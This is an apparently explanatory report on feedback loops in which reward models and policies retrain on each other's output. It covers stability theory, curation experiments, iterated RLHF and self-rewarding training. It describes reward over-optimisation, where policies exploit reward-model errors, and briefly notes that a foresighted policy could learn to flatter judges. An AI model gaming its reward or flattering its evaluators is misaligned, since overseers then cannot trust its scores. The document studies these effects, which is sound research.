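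Averaging the two newest datasets raises the limit from 1 to 2/√3, or about 1.155. The two limits apply to the same set of problems only when C is close to 1, meaning the model hardly changes which inputs turn up. The gain is modest, but some loops that would never settle on the newest data alone can settle if the developer keeps the previous dataset. Khorsandi and colleagues also have proofs for longer averages, but the average of two gives the best limit so far.

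In the bonus example with a = −1.5, averaging the last two datasets makes the swings shrink instead of grow, and the bonus approaches 0.4. With a = 1.5, averaging only slows the growth, from a factor of 1.5 per round to about 1.32. In this example, a habit that reinforces itself strongly enough to grow without limit will do so even if the developer keeps the older data.

Khorsandi and colleagues also tested mixtures on simulated credit applications, in which rejected applicants replace some of their details with those of other people. They measured how much each model's loss changed when applicants reacted to it. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change, especially in the early rounds, and longer histories brought smaller and smaller further reductions. Khorsandi and colleagues also prove that, in the original setting of Perdomo and colleagues, no weighting of past datasets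 can guarantee a factor smaller than half of εL/γ.

Retraining on a mixture of old datasets has the same stable models as retraining on the newest dataset alone. If a stable reward model overvalues a stock phrase, keeping old data may help the loop reach that model more smoothly, but it won't remove the error.

Reference data differ because they don't respond to the model. If only a share η of the training data responds, the sensitivity falls from ε to ηε. With a = 1.5 and half of the data fixed, the bonus settles at 4 instead of growing without limit. With four fifths fixed, it settles at 1.43, much closer to its value of 1 without feedback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a related result by Bertrand and colleagues, who proved that generative models retrained partly on their own output settle if the generated share is small enough. A corpus from before the loop began can serve as reference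 data, but last year's crawl already contains text shaped by the loop.

### The theory in 2026

A series of models can be stable on average even when no single model is. Farina and Perdomo show this for any no-regret method, meaning one whose average loss over time ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Picking at random among all the models that the method has produced gives a stable mixture, meaning that no single model would have done better, on average, on the data those models produced. The result holds no matter how the data respond to the models.

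In the example with the cutoff at ½, retraining on only the newest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all past outcomes gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, and so on, which approaches ½ even though no stable model exists. For squared error, retraining on all past data is a no-regret method, which is another reason to keep old datasets.

Finding a single stable model can be much harder. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that once εL/γ exceeds 1, the task can be as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class that includes fixed-point problems with no known fast general method. Mixtures avoid this difficulty, but their guarantees still rely mostly on convex losses.

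They don't rule out extreme rewards either. Regret guarantees for methods such as gradient descent normally assume that the parameters stay within fixed limits. If the bonus in the runaway example can't exceed 10, retraining raises it to 10 and keeps it there. Without the limit, retraining on the resulting data would give a bonus of 16, but 10 is the closest permitted value, so the model is stable in the formal sense.

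Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a result by Li and Wai for losses that are not convex, as in neural networks trained in the usual way. Training in small steps reaches a model whose loss has almost no slope on the data that the model produces. Further small steps would barely change the model, though a very different one might fit the same data better.

The largest gap is in measurement. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of real models and collecting the data that followed each one. Most experiments take a fixed dataset and add an artificial rule for how people respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues also warn in their survey that repeated retraining is practical only when new data are cheap, as they may be in a laboratory but are not on the web.

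A laboratory could start by estimating ε for its own reward models. It would train two slightly different reward models, train a policy on each from the same starting point, and build the next set of pairs from each policy's text. It would then compare the difference between the two datasets with the difference between the two models' rewards. Refitting a reward model to each dataset would show directly whether one round had narrowed or widened the original difference.

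## What happens when the model and its reward change each other?

Performative prediction uses a single function, D, to represent everything that happens between one reward model and the next dataset. Other researchers model this process in more detail, tracking from round to round the mix of outputs a model produces and the reward used to select which of them the next model trains on. Even the simplest version, which keeps the reward fixed, explains much about what reference data can and can't do.

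### A fixed reward

In the loop that Ferbach and colleagues study, a chooser picks one of a model's K candidates and the next model trains on the picks. They prove that when the picks are the only training data, each round raises the average of e^r by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest value of e^r)

The guaranteed gain is therefore largest while the outputs still differ a lot in reward, and it falls to zero when they all score the same. Eventually the model produces only the highest-scoring of the outputs it could produce at the start. Outputs that tie for first place keep their original proportions relative to each other, so in theory, variety that doesn't affect the reward survives.

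Researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, an image generator made 50,000 pictures, and the researchers kept 2,500 of them based on rewards from a frozen classifier. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator's output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

A second run, more worrying for anyone who trains reward models, used the classifier's confidence in whichever class it picked as the reward. Although this reward didn't target any particular class, the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew more unequal over the rounds. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose for a while before levelling off.

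Real data hold the model back because a pick from K candidates can make an output at most K times as common in one round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the synthetic share η is below 1/K, the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference data however long the loop runs. Their limit is the logarithm of

(1 − η) / (1 − Kη)

The same ratio also caps how common each output can ever become, relative to its frequency in the reference data. With two candidates and a synthetic share of 0.25, for example, the cap is 1.5 times that frequency.

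### A habit found in one text in a hundred

An illustration with invented numbers shows where this limit comes from. Suppose that 1% of human texts contain a certain turn of phrase, that the first model copies this proportion exactly, and that selection doubles the odds of the phrase in every round. (A chooser with many candidates would do this if the phrase earned an extra 0.69 points of reward.)

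If the model trains only on curated output, the share of texts containing the phrase rises from 1% to 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24%, 39% and 56% over seven rounds, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

With reference data in the mix, a share p in one round becomes

(1 − η) × 1% + η × 2p / (1 + p)

in the next. The table gives the level at which the phrase settles, and repeats the calculation for a phrase ten times rarer in the reference data.

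| Synthetic share η | Phrase in 1% of reference texts | Phrase in 0.1% of reference texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | 51% | 50% |
| 1 (curated output only) | 100% | 100% |

The jump between η = 0.25 and η = 0.75 occurs because selection roughly doubles the phrase's share while it is rare, but only a fraction η of the next training set has gone through selection. Each round therefore multiplies the share by about 2η, and the reference data then add a little more. With η = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.5, so the phrase loses half its share each round, regains 0.75 percentage points from the reference data, and settles at 1.5%. With η = 0.75, the multiplier is 1.5, and the phrase spreads until it is so common that doubling its odds no longer adds much. It spreads slowly, reaching 18% of texts after seven rounds and 33% after ten.

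The threshold here is a synthetic share of one half because selection doubles the odds. If selection multiplies the odds by m, the threshold is 1/m. A bonus of 0.1 points gives a threshold of about 90%, and a bonus of five points gives one below 1%.

Cleaning the reference data helps below the threshold, where making the phrase ten times rarer in that data makes it ten times rarer in the end. Above the threshold, cleaning has almost no effect, and the developer has to weaken the selection or reduce the synthetic share.

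Adding reference data weakens the effect of selection but doesn't change its direction. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes CIFAR-10 runs in which an attacker tampered with preference labels, targeting 20% of the pairs. Adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model in these runs.

### Choosers who disagree

A single fixed reward does not describe the preferences of many people well. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random noise to each candidate's reward to represent both differences between people and one person's inconsistency. When there are very many candidates, the noise averages out, and selection acts as if each text had one score, the average of e^(reward + noise).

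That average can favour a text that divides people. Suppose everyone gives text A a reward of 1, while half of the people give text B a reward of 2 and the other half give it −1. B has the lower average reward, 0.5, but its average of e^reward is 3.9, compared with 2.7 for A. Repeated selection would then eliminate A. This assumes that the noise is independent for each candidate, as if a different person had rated each one. If one person with settled tastes compared all the candidates, A would get 57% of the picks from an even mix of A and B.

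Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop with reference data settles, which Ferbach and colleagues had left open. If the synthetic share η is below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates per request, there is exactly one end state, and each round multiplies the distance from it by at most ηK. Midjourney offers four pictures per request, so the synthetic share would have to stay below 25%. If there are unlimited candidates and the reference data include some of the highest-scoring texts, any amount of reference data is enough.

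Oddly, the required share of reference data grows with K but is almost zero when K is infinite. Zhao and colleagues list this as an open problem. The 1/K limit may well come from the method of proof, and loops with a larger synthetic share may well settle too.

Their other result concerns small errors in the reward. Suppose two phrasings score 1.00 and 0.99. If the model trains only on curated output, it eventually produces only the first phrasing. An error that adds 0.02 to the second phrasing's score makes it eventually produce only the second instead. But with two candidates and a synthetic share of 0.25, the theorem guarantees that errors of up to 0.02 move at most 0.5% of the probability from some texts to others.

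### Preferences that follow the model

Wei and colleagues let the reward move as well. They describe each output x by a list of features, φ(x), such as a classifier's probabilities for ten classes of picture. A second list, w, holds the users' preferences, with one number per feature. The reward is the weighted sum w · φ(x), which always lies between −1 and 1. In each round the model changes first:

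p_(t+1)(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p_t(x) × H_t(x)

H is the factor by which selection makes an output more or less common. With very many candidates, H is e^(τ × r(x)) divided by the average of e^(τ × r(x)) over the model's outputs. τ measures how consistently users pick the candidate with the higher reward. Given one candidate with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0, they pick the better one 73% of the time when τ = 1 and 99.3% when τ = 5.

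Then the preferences move part of the way towards whatever the new model produces:

w_(t+1) = (1 − α) × w_t + α × (average features of the new model's output)

The adaptation rate α lies between 0 and 1. (Wei and colleagues write β for it, but β already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.)

Suppose a model produces ten classes of picture equally often, users want only airplanes, and τ = 5. An airplane then has e^5 ≈ 148 times the weight of any other picture, so airplanes make up 94% of the picks. With a synthetic share of 0.5 and reference pictures spread evenly across the classes, 52% of the next model's output is airplanes. If α = 0.3, users' preference for airplanes falls from 1 to 0.86 because they now see other pictures too, and their preference for each of the other classes rises from 0 to 0.016.

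Some evidence suggests that people's tastes do change in this way. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant shifted their views on the topic.

The paper is about users' preferences. Treating w as the parameters of a reward model that a developer refits to the corpus is this report's interpretation, and it fits some ways of building pairs much better than others. It fits a quality filter whose good examples come from the newest corpus and whose bad examples come from a fixed pool, since such a filter moves towards whatever the policy writes more of. It doesn't fit pairs in which the policy's text is chosen and rejected equally often, or is always rejected. A developer who refits the reward model from scratch replaces the old one entirely, which corresponds to α = 1. The value of α affects the path to the possible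 end states but doesn't change what they are.

### Many outcomes without reference data, one with enough of it

When the model trains only on curated output, each possible output has an end state in which the model produces only that output and users want only that output. With ten classes of output, there are ten such states. An even mix of all ten is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If one class gets slightly ahead, users' preferences move towards it, selection favours it, and its lead grows.

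Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in", but they prove it only for a class that starts far ahead. For ten fully distinct classes with many candidates and τ = 5, the proof requires the winner to start with more than 87.5% of the output and the users' preferences to be close to it already. With two candidates at a time, the required share rises above 99.99%.

Lock-in also requires outputs to differ in their features. Two outputs with the same features, such as two phrasings that the reward model scores identically, always earn the same reward, so selection does not change their relative proportions, though random error in training still might.

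With reference data, the result is the opposite. Wei and colleagues prove that if

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

there is a single end state for the model and the preferences together, and the loop approaches it from any starting point. The proof uses the shrinking-distance argument from performative prediction. L_p limits how much a change in the model's output can affect the picks, and L_w does the same for a change in preferences. They depend only on τ:

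L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ × e^(4τ)

### The experiments on pictures and news

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 again. In each of 20 rounds, an image generator made 10,000 pictures, and simulated users with τ = 5 picked 5,000 of them. The researchers then trained the generator for 1,000 steps on 5,000 pictures, a mix of picked and real ones at the chosen ratio. The features came from a frozen classifier, and the preferences came from the second update rule.

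When the training sets contained only curated output, a starting preference for airplanes raised their share from about 10% to more than 95%. A starting preference for cats had the same effect on cats. When 90% of each training set consisted of real pictures, all ten classes stayed close to 10% in both cases.

| Synthetic share | Outcome after 20 rounds, starting from a preference for airplanes |
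|---|---|
| 1.0 | More than 95% airplanes |
| 0.8 | Slightly less concentrated |
| 0.5 | About 50% airplanes |
| 0.2 | Fewer than 50% airplanes, other classes above 8% |
| 0.1 | Close to an even mix |

A different kind of image generator shifted toward airplanes more slowly. After ten rounds, airplanes made up between 58.3% and 59.0% of its images in three runs. Because the runs agree so closely, the trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

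In the text experiment, which is closer to the subject of reward models, Wei and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and AG News, a collection of news texts in four categories. Each round, GPT-2 wrote 5,000 texts and the simulated users picked 2,500 of them. With only curated output and a starting preference for sports, more than 90% of the texts were about sports by the tenth round. With a starting preference for science and technology, that topic came to dominate in the same way, and reference data again limited the effect.

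In all these runs, the models changed more gradually than the theory predicts. According to the update rule, airplanes should reach 94% after one round, and sports 98%. The second image generator, for example, was still below 60% airplanes after ten rounds. This may be partly because the researchers kept half of the candidates. If no picture can count twice, a class can at most double its share in a round. Short training runs probably slow the change as well.

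The gap between prediction and experiment is larger when selection is weak. At τ = 1, the update rule predicts more than 90% airplanes after five rounds, but the classes stayed close to balanced in the experiment. Wei and colleagues attribute this to nearly equal selection weights, though a clear picture of an airplane still has 2.7 times the weight of a clear picture of a cat. So a small advantage does not always compound in practice as the update rule predicts, which is mildly reassuring about small errors in a reward.

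The main experiment also involves less co-evolution than the paper's title suggests. Its adaptation rate was 0.01, so 82% of the original preference remained after 20 rounds, and users who began by wanting airplanes still wanted them at the end. The runs with curated output therefore nearly repeat what Ferbach and colleagues found with a fixed reward. They don't show chance features of the model's early output determining what people want.

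A run with an adaptation rate of 0.3 is better evidence. The users' preference for airplanes weakened at first because they were seeing an even mix. As airplanes became more common, the preference strengthened again and the concentration resumed, though it took longer than with nearly fixed preferences. This is the feedback the theory describes, but this run also started with users who wanted only airplanes.

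### Testing the guarantee

The formulas for L_p and L_w make it easy to check how much curated output the theorem permits.

| Selection strength τ | Chance of picking a reward of 1 over a reward of 0 | Largest synthetic share the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 1 in 6 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1 in 8.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 in 357 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 1 in 265,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 in 10.7 billion |

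The theorem never covers a synthetic share above one sixth, even when users choose almost at random. At τ = 5, the strength used in the experiments, the limit is so low that even one synthetic picture in a training set of 5,000 would exceed it. The experiment with a synthetic share of 0.1 exceeds it by a factor of about a billion. That experiment's stability is consistent with the theorem's conclusion, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

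The limit is strict because the proof assumes the worst case at every step. With no selection, each round would just mix the model's own output with reference data, and the loop would settle for any synthetic share below 1, but the theorem still requires a share below one sixth. A small part of that gap arises because the theorem uses a value of L_p twice as large as its proof requires. Halving L_p would raise the limit to one third for very weak selection but hardly change it at τ = 5.

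For this report, we calculated a more useful figure directly from the two update rules. We assumed ten equally common classes of reference picture, features that identify each class exactly, unlimited candidates and τ = 5. When the synthetic share is below about 43%, the only resting point is the even mix. Above that, lock-in states also appear. At a synthetic share of 50%, for instance, airplanes can settle at either 10% or about 50%, depending on where the loop starts. Above a synthetic share of about 67%, the even mix becomes unstable.

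By this calculation, a loop with a synthetic share of 0.1 should eventually lose the influence of its starting point, but 20 rounds are too few to show it. At an adaptation rate of 0.01, the original preference takes about 300 rounds to fade to 5% of its strength. The update rule puts airplanes at about 19% while users still want airplanes, and cats at about 19% while they still want cats. The two runs looked alike mainly because nine tenths of their training data were the same even mix of real pictures. A longer run, or one with a faster adaptation rate, would test the claim properly.

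The reward in these runs was nearly fixed, so the theorem of Zhao and colleagues explains their stability better. It applies at τ = 5, and with unlimited candidates it requires only some reference data. But it doesn't cover a reward that changes a lot.

### Choosing the cheapest reference data

If reference data determine the end state, a developer can choose them to get a particular one. Wei and colleagues give a method for keeping certain kinds of output above a minimum share at the lowest cost. The exact problem is hard, because it requires knowing the end state for every possible mixture. They replace it with a worst case, in which nothing of the protected kind survives selection. The reference data must then supply the whole minimum themselves:

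(1 − η) × (share of the protected kind in the reference data) ≥ minimum share

For a fixed η, this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The method solves it for many values of η and keeps the solution with the lowest objective value.

The aim of the CIFAR-10 test was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks above 8% each, with invented prices of 30, 28, 27 and 25 per picture. In the worst case, the solution is easy to work out by hand. Eight per cent of 5,000 pictures is 400, and buying that many of each protected class costs 44,000 in total. Any further reference pictures can be automobiles at a price of 1, and the developer saves money by replacing most of those with curated output. The resulting synthetic share is 0.67.

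| Reference data | Synthetic share | Cost per round | Lowest share among the protected classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of ten classes | 0.5 | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mix of ten classes | 0.2 | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 0.67 | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix met all four targets and cost a third less than the even mix that also met them. An even mix at the designed mix's price would have a synthetic share of about 0.46, close to the setting that failed.

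This method works in more cases than the theorem behind it covers. Wei and colleagues derive it for the single end state, which they can guarantee only when the synthetic share is tiny. But the first update rule adds (1 − η) × p_ref to the model's output in every round, whatever the users pick, so the minimum holds even if the loop never settles.

The calculation assumes that a model reproduces the proportions in its training data, and GPT-2 did not. When Wei and colleagues trained it only on an equal mix of the four news categories, it wrote them in unequal proportions. They wanted at least 15% world news, but GPT-2 had been producing only about 37.5% as much as predicted, so they raised the target in the calculation to 40%. World news then made up at least 40% of the training data but still only 14.04% of GPT-2's output.

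A developer who worries about a stock phrase wants to limit how often it appears. The same formula can set that limit by guaranteeing a minimum share of texts without the phrase. If 1% of reference texts contain the phrase and the developer wants a guarantee that it stays below 5%, the synthetic share can't exceed about 4%. In the earlier illustration, a synthetic share of 25% kept the phrase at 1.5%, but that relied on knowing how strongly selection favoured it. The guarantee requires a much lower synthetic share because it covers any reward. It also works only for a phrase that somebody has already noticed.

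### How much of the loop the experiments cover

None of the experiments examined here runs the whole loop, which would mean fitting a reward to a corpus, training a policy on that reward, and adding the policy's text to the corpus used to fit the next reward. Ferbach and colleagues kept the reward fixed. Wei and colleagues changed it with a formula instead of training a reward model on text. Both followed one model at a time, although *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) argues that selection can have different effects when several models train on each other's output.

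A modest extension of the GPT-2 experiment would close the loop. After each round, the researchers could build pairs from the current corpus, fit a reward model to them with the Bradley–Terry loss, and use its scores instead of the simulated users to make the next selection. They could then vary where the rejected texts come from, a factor the formula for w omits.

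## When does retraining the reward on the policy's own output add to its errors?

Laboratories already retrain reward models on text that their policies wrote, usually to try to fix mistakes in the reward. Experiments on this practice come closer to the loop's fourth step than experiments with frozen classifiers and simulated users, but all of them were run inside a laboratory, without the text passing through the web.

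### Over-optimisation and the usual remedy

A policy that trains for long enough on a fixed reward model starts to exploit that model's mistakes, which researchers call over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton gave the standard demonstration in 2023. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. As training went on, the policy's score from the smaller model kept rising while its gold score peaked and then fell.

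One problem is that the policy's new answers look less and less like the text the reward model was trained on. The obvious remedy is iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means collecting pairs of answers from the current policy, having judges label them, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that researchers at Anthropic first used this method in 2022, because their reward model had seen too few high-scoring answers to judge them well.

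### The half of the gradient that training leaves out

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this remedy can fail because each round of policy training treats the reward as fixed. Let J(θ, w) be what the policy maximises, the average reward minus the KL penalty, where θ now stands for the policy's parameters and w for the reward model's. Once the policy has changed, the developer refits the reward model to the policy's new answers and gets new parameters, w*(θ). A policy that took the refitting into account would maximise J(θ, w*(θ)). Its gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, has two parts:

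full gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (dw*/dθ)ᵀ × ∂J/∂w

The first part is what the policy can gain under the current reward. The second is what it gains or loses because its answers change the next reward. Gauthier and colleagues call this second part parameter steering, and they calculate the response of the reward model as

dw*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂w²)⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂w∂θ

where L is the reward model's loss. The last factor measures how hard a change in the policy pushes on the fit, and the curvature of the loss determines how far the fit moves in response.

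Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first and a follower responds. Ordinary training algorithms compute only the first part of the gradient, so they leave out the follower's response. Repeating this can at best reach a stable point, whereas following the full gradient aims for a point that is optimal under the policy's objective.

The same result can be written as a correction to the reward of each answer y:

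effective reward(y) = r(y) + g · I(y)

I(y) is the change in w that would follow from putting slightly more of answer y into the reward model's data, and g is the direction in which a change in w raises the policy's average reward fastest. The exact correction is too expensive for a large model. When the reward model learns from scores with a squared-error loss, Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by

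−(r(y) − U(y)) × ‖∇r(y)‖²

U(y) is the answer's true quality, and ∇r(y) is the gradient of its reward with respect to w. Answers that the reward model overrates get a penalty, and those it underrates get a bonus.

Foresight should help here for a simple reason, although the paper doesn't make this argument. If the reward model includes a free constant and has no penalty on its weights, the best squared-error fit has an average error of zero on the data it was fitted to. Those data are the policy's answers, so after refitting, the policy's average reward equals its average true quality. A policy that maximises its reward after refitting therefore maximises true quality, minus the KL penalty. The argument doesn't carry over exactly to Bradley–Terry pairs. It also depends on accurate labels, because a foresighted policy will learn to flatter judges who are easily flattered.

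### Correct labels that fail to correct the reward

The simplest example replaces each answer with a list of 50 numbers. Only the first three can add to quality, which peaks at 10 when those three each equal 2 and the other 47 are zero. The reward is a weighted sum of all 50. It starts with weights near 1 on the first three and small random weights on the rest, so the other 47 numbers slightly raise or lower the reward even though they can't add to quality.

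In each of 300 rounds, the policy takes a small step to increase the reward minus a penalty on large numbers, which stands in for the KL penalty. The reward model then moves its score for the policy's latest answer slightly towards that answer's true quality. With ordinary training, the policy keeps increasing the worthless numbers, and true quality drops while the reward stays high. With the correction added, the policy ends close to the best answer.

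Every label in this example is correct, yet retraining doesn't fix the weights. Gauthier and colleagues prove why in a simplified version where the policy always gives the best answer for the current reward. Each number in that answer, useful or worthless, is proportional to its weight in the reward. When an answer turns out better than predicted, the reward model therefore raises all its weights by the same percentage. Weights of 1 on a useful number and 0.1 on a worthless one might become 1.2 and 0.12, even though the worthless number added nothing to the answer's quality. The labels can't separate the two because the policy never produces one without the other.

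With the example's settings and starting errors of average size, the equations in that proof give a final quality of about 3.9 out of 10. The best answer in the same fixed direction would have a quality of about 6.0. The policy overshoots that answer because a weighted sum keeps rising in that direction, while true quality peaks and then falls.

Gauthier and colleagues expect collapse mainly when the reward model is too simple to represent true quality. They varied the reward model's size in a second simulation, where each answer was ten numbers and the reward model was a small neural network. When the network had two layers of 32 units, the policy approached the best answer and then drifted away. This problem largely disappeared with two layers of 256 units.

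Collapse also depended on how many past answers the reward model trained on. The small network normally used the latest 50, and changing that to 1 or 500 did not reliably help. When it used every answer since the start, ordinary training came close to the best answer, even with only 32 units per layer. So a simple reward model raises the risk of collapse but is not enough on its own to cause it.

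### The Llama experiment

Gauthier and colleagues also ran the loop with language models. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The reward model was built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, and only its final scoring layer was trained. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest reward. The reward model then trained on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer from a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The frozen copy also supplied the label for the comparison.

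One version of the correction used the frozen model's scores directly. The other used the last retraining instead. If that update had lowered an answer's lead over the reference, the reward model had probably been overrating the answer. This estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the resulting policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

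| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from the frozen model's scores, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from the last retraining, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| First correction against second | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result is clear, and the second is borderline (p = 0.029 in a one-sided test). Neither shows that ordinary training collapsed, because nobody compared the three policies with the model they started from. Ordinary training may have made the answers worse or just improved them less.

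The frozen model was a copy of the policy's starting point, and it scored an answer by how predictable the words were to it, so a correction based on those scores pulls the policy back towards text that the starting model would have written. That could improve truthfulness for reasons unrelated to parameter steering. Judging by the published examples, the corrected policy also seems to decline to answer often, and the judge was instructed to penalise confident errors. A developer with human judges could only use the second correction, because the first needs a verdict on all eight candidates in every round.

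### Four rounds in which the error shrank

Wolf and colleagues got a more encouraging result from iterated training. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 and 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion stood in for human judges. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and a new reward model was trained on the labels. The policy was then trained on that reward for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every variant.

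The KL penalty was extremely weak (β = 0.0001), so it did little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward. In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence with every method of choosing the reward model's training data. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, mostly in the first three. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every setup.

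Average scores understate the errors that remained. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distribution of scores from the reward model and the gold model, because training pushes a policy toward the highest scores, where a few large errors can cause much of the harm. By that measure, the two models diverged again late in every round, as the policy moved far from its starting point.

They varied the procedure in three ways:

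- **Training data.** The reward model learned from the newest pairs, from all pairs so far, or from an equal sample of each round's pairs that kept the total constant. Using all pairs worked best, clearly so from the second round on.
- **Combining reward models.** The policy trained on the newest reward model, on the average or the minimum of all reward models so far, or on a single model with averaged weights. With the smaller reward models, none of the combinations clearly beat the newest model alone. With the larger ones, the average and the minimum came close to the results of pooling the data.
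- **Starting point of the policy.** Each round began from the original model, from the previous round's policy, or from a blend of earlier ones. Starting afresh was the most reliable.

The third choice mattered a great deal. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Blending produced steady improvement on average but could not fix the worst runs, because improving the reward does not help once a policy has lost most of its variety.

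Wolf and colleagues note that the convergence theorem of performative prediction does not guarantee that their loop will converge, because policy training can turn a tiny change in reward into a very different policy. Their loop still improved over four rounds, but that is too few to show that it would converge.

### Where the fresh labels come from

In both papers, the labels come from a fixed judge that the loop can't influence, so the honesty of the labels doesn't explain why the papers disagree. The details of the loop more likely explain it, and the two sets of results agree rather well on them.

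| Experiment | Data for the reward model | Where each round's policy starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, small network | Latest 50 answers | Previous policy | Drifts away from the best answer |
| Gauthier and colleagues, small network | All answers so far | Previous policy | Approaches the best answer |
| Wolf and colleagues | Equal sample of all rounds | Previous policy | Average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four |
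| Wolf and colleagues | All pairs so far | Original model | Improves over the rounds, with some over-optimisation left |

Retraining with fixed outside labels has both succeeded and failed, so the labels don't guarantee that it will correct the reward's errors. Without them, though, retraining has no basis for correcting those errors.

Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a stock phrase a bonus of one point, and the next reward model learns from pairs of texts that differ only in that phrase. An outside judge who doesn't care about the phrase labels some of the pairs, preferring each version half of the time. The current reward model labels the rest in one of two ways. It can draw each label at random with the probability it predicts, so that the phrase wins 73% of the time, or it can always pick the higher-scoring text. Training on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss then determines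 the next model's bonus for the phrase.

| Share of labels from the outside judge | Next bonus, labels drawn at the predicted odds | Next bonus, higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | Grows without limit |
| 50% | 0.47 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Labels drawn at the predicted odds reproduce the error exactly if no labels come from outside. Always picking the higher-scoring text is more common and worse, because it turns a slight preference into a certainty. The values in the right-hand column don't depend on the size of the original error, so a bonus of 0.01 would also become 1.10 with half the labels from outside. Real pairs of texts differ in many other ways, so a bonus of 0.01 would decide only the closest comparisons and the exaggeration would be much milder.

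### A judge that changes along with the policy

In self-rewarding training, a single language model writes answers and judges them. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, ran an experiment that isolates the effect of letting the judge change. In each round of their main method, the model writes five answers to each prompt, judges them, and trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They use "self-reward fidelity" to mean the model's agreement with an outside judge, here OpenAI's GPT-5, on the model's own current answers.

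One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer safely, flipping some of the first-round labels to set the fidelity at a chosen level. In one branch, the updated model then judged the later rounds, as usual. In the other, a frozen copy of the original model judged them while the policy kept learning. Both branches shared the same first round, so any later difference must come from the judge.

| Fidelity of the first round's labels | Later change in share of good answers, judge changes | Later change, judge frozen |
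|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 points | Between −0.1 and 0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 | Between −0.1 and 0 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

The researchers corrupted labels only once, but the branch with the changing judge kept getting worse for two more rounds. The bad labels had damaged the policy, and because the policy and judge use the same parameters, the damage reached the next round's labels. This is the clearest case in the evidence here of a reward passing on its errors through its own output. However, the errors travel through shared parameters, whereas in the web route they travel through a corpus that somebody uses to fit a new reward model.

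A model can collapse after training on its own judgements even when nobody has tampered with them. Llama-3.2-3B started with a fidelity of 71.8%, and its share of good answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds of this training. The larger Llama model started with a fidelity of 84.8%, and its share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. When Zhu and colleagues corrected enough of the smaller model's labels to raise its fidelity above about 77%, it improved too, at least for a round or two. The threshold seems to depend on the model and the task, so these figures are not safe limits for other systems.

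Freezing the judge stops errors from spreading but doesn't remove any, whereas a judge that is mostly right can improve along with its policy if it keeps learning. On unaltered data, the frozen copy of the larger model still agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of answers after three rounds, while the judge that kept learning reached 91.1%. The policy also did slightly better with the changing judge.

As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues propose halving the part of each parameter update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 chosen answers. With this restriction, the smaller model ended at 84.4% good answers instead of 45.4%, though this was still below where it started. The method needs no outside labels, so it limits useful changes of judgement as well as harmful ones. In a check on unaltered data, 45% of what it removed would have brought the model closer to an outside judge's labels, and 40%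 would have taken it further away.

### Accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide

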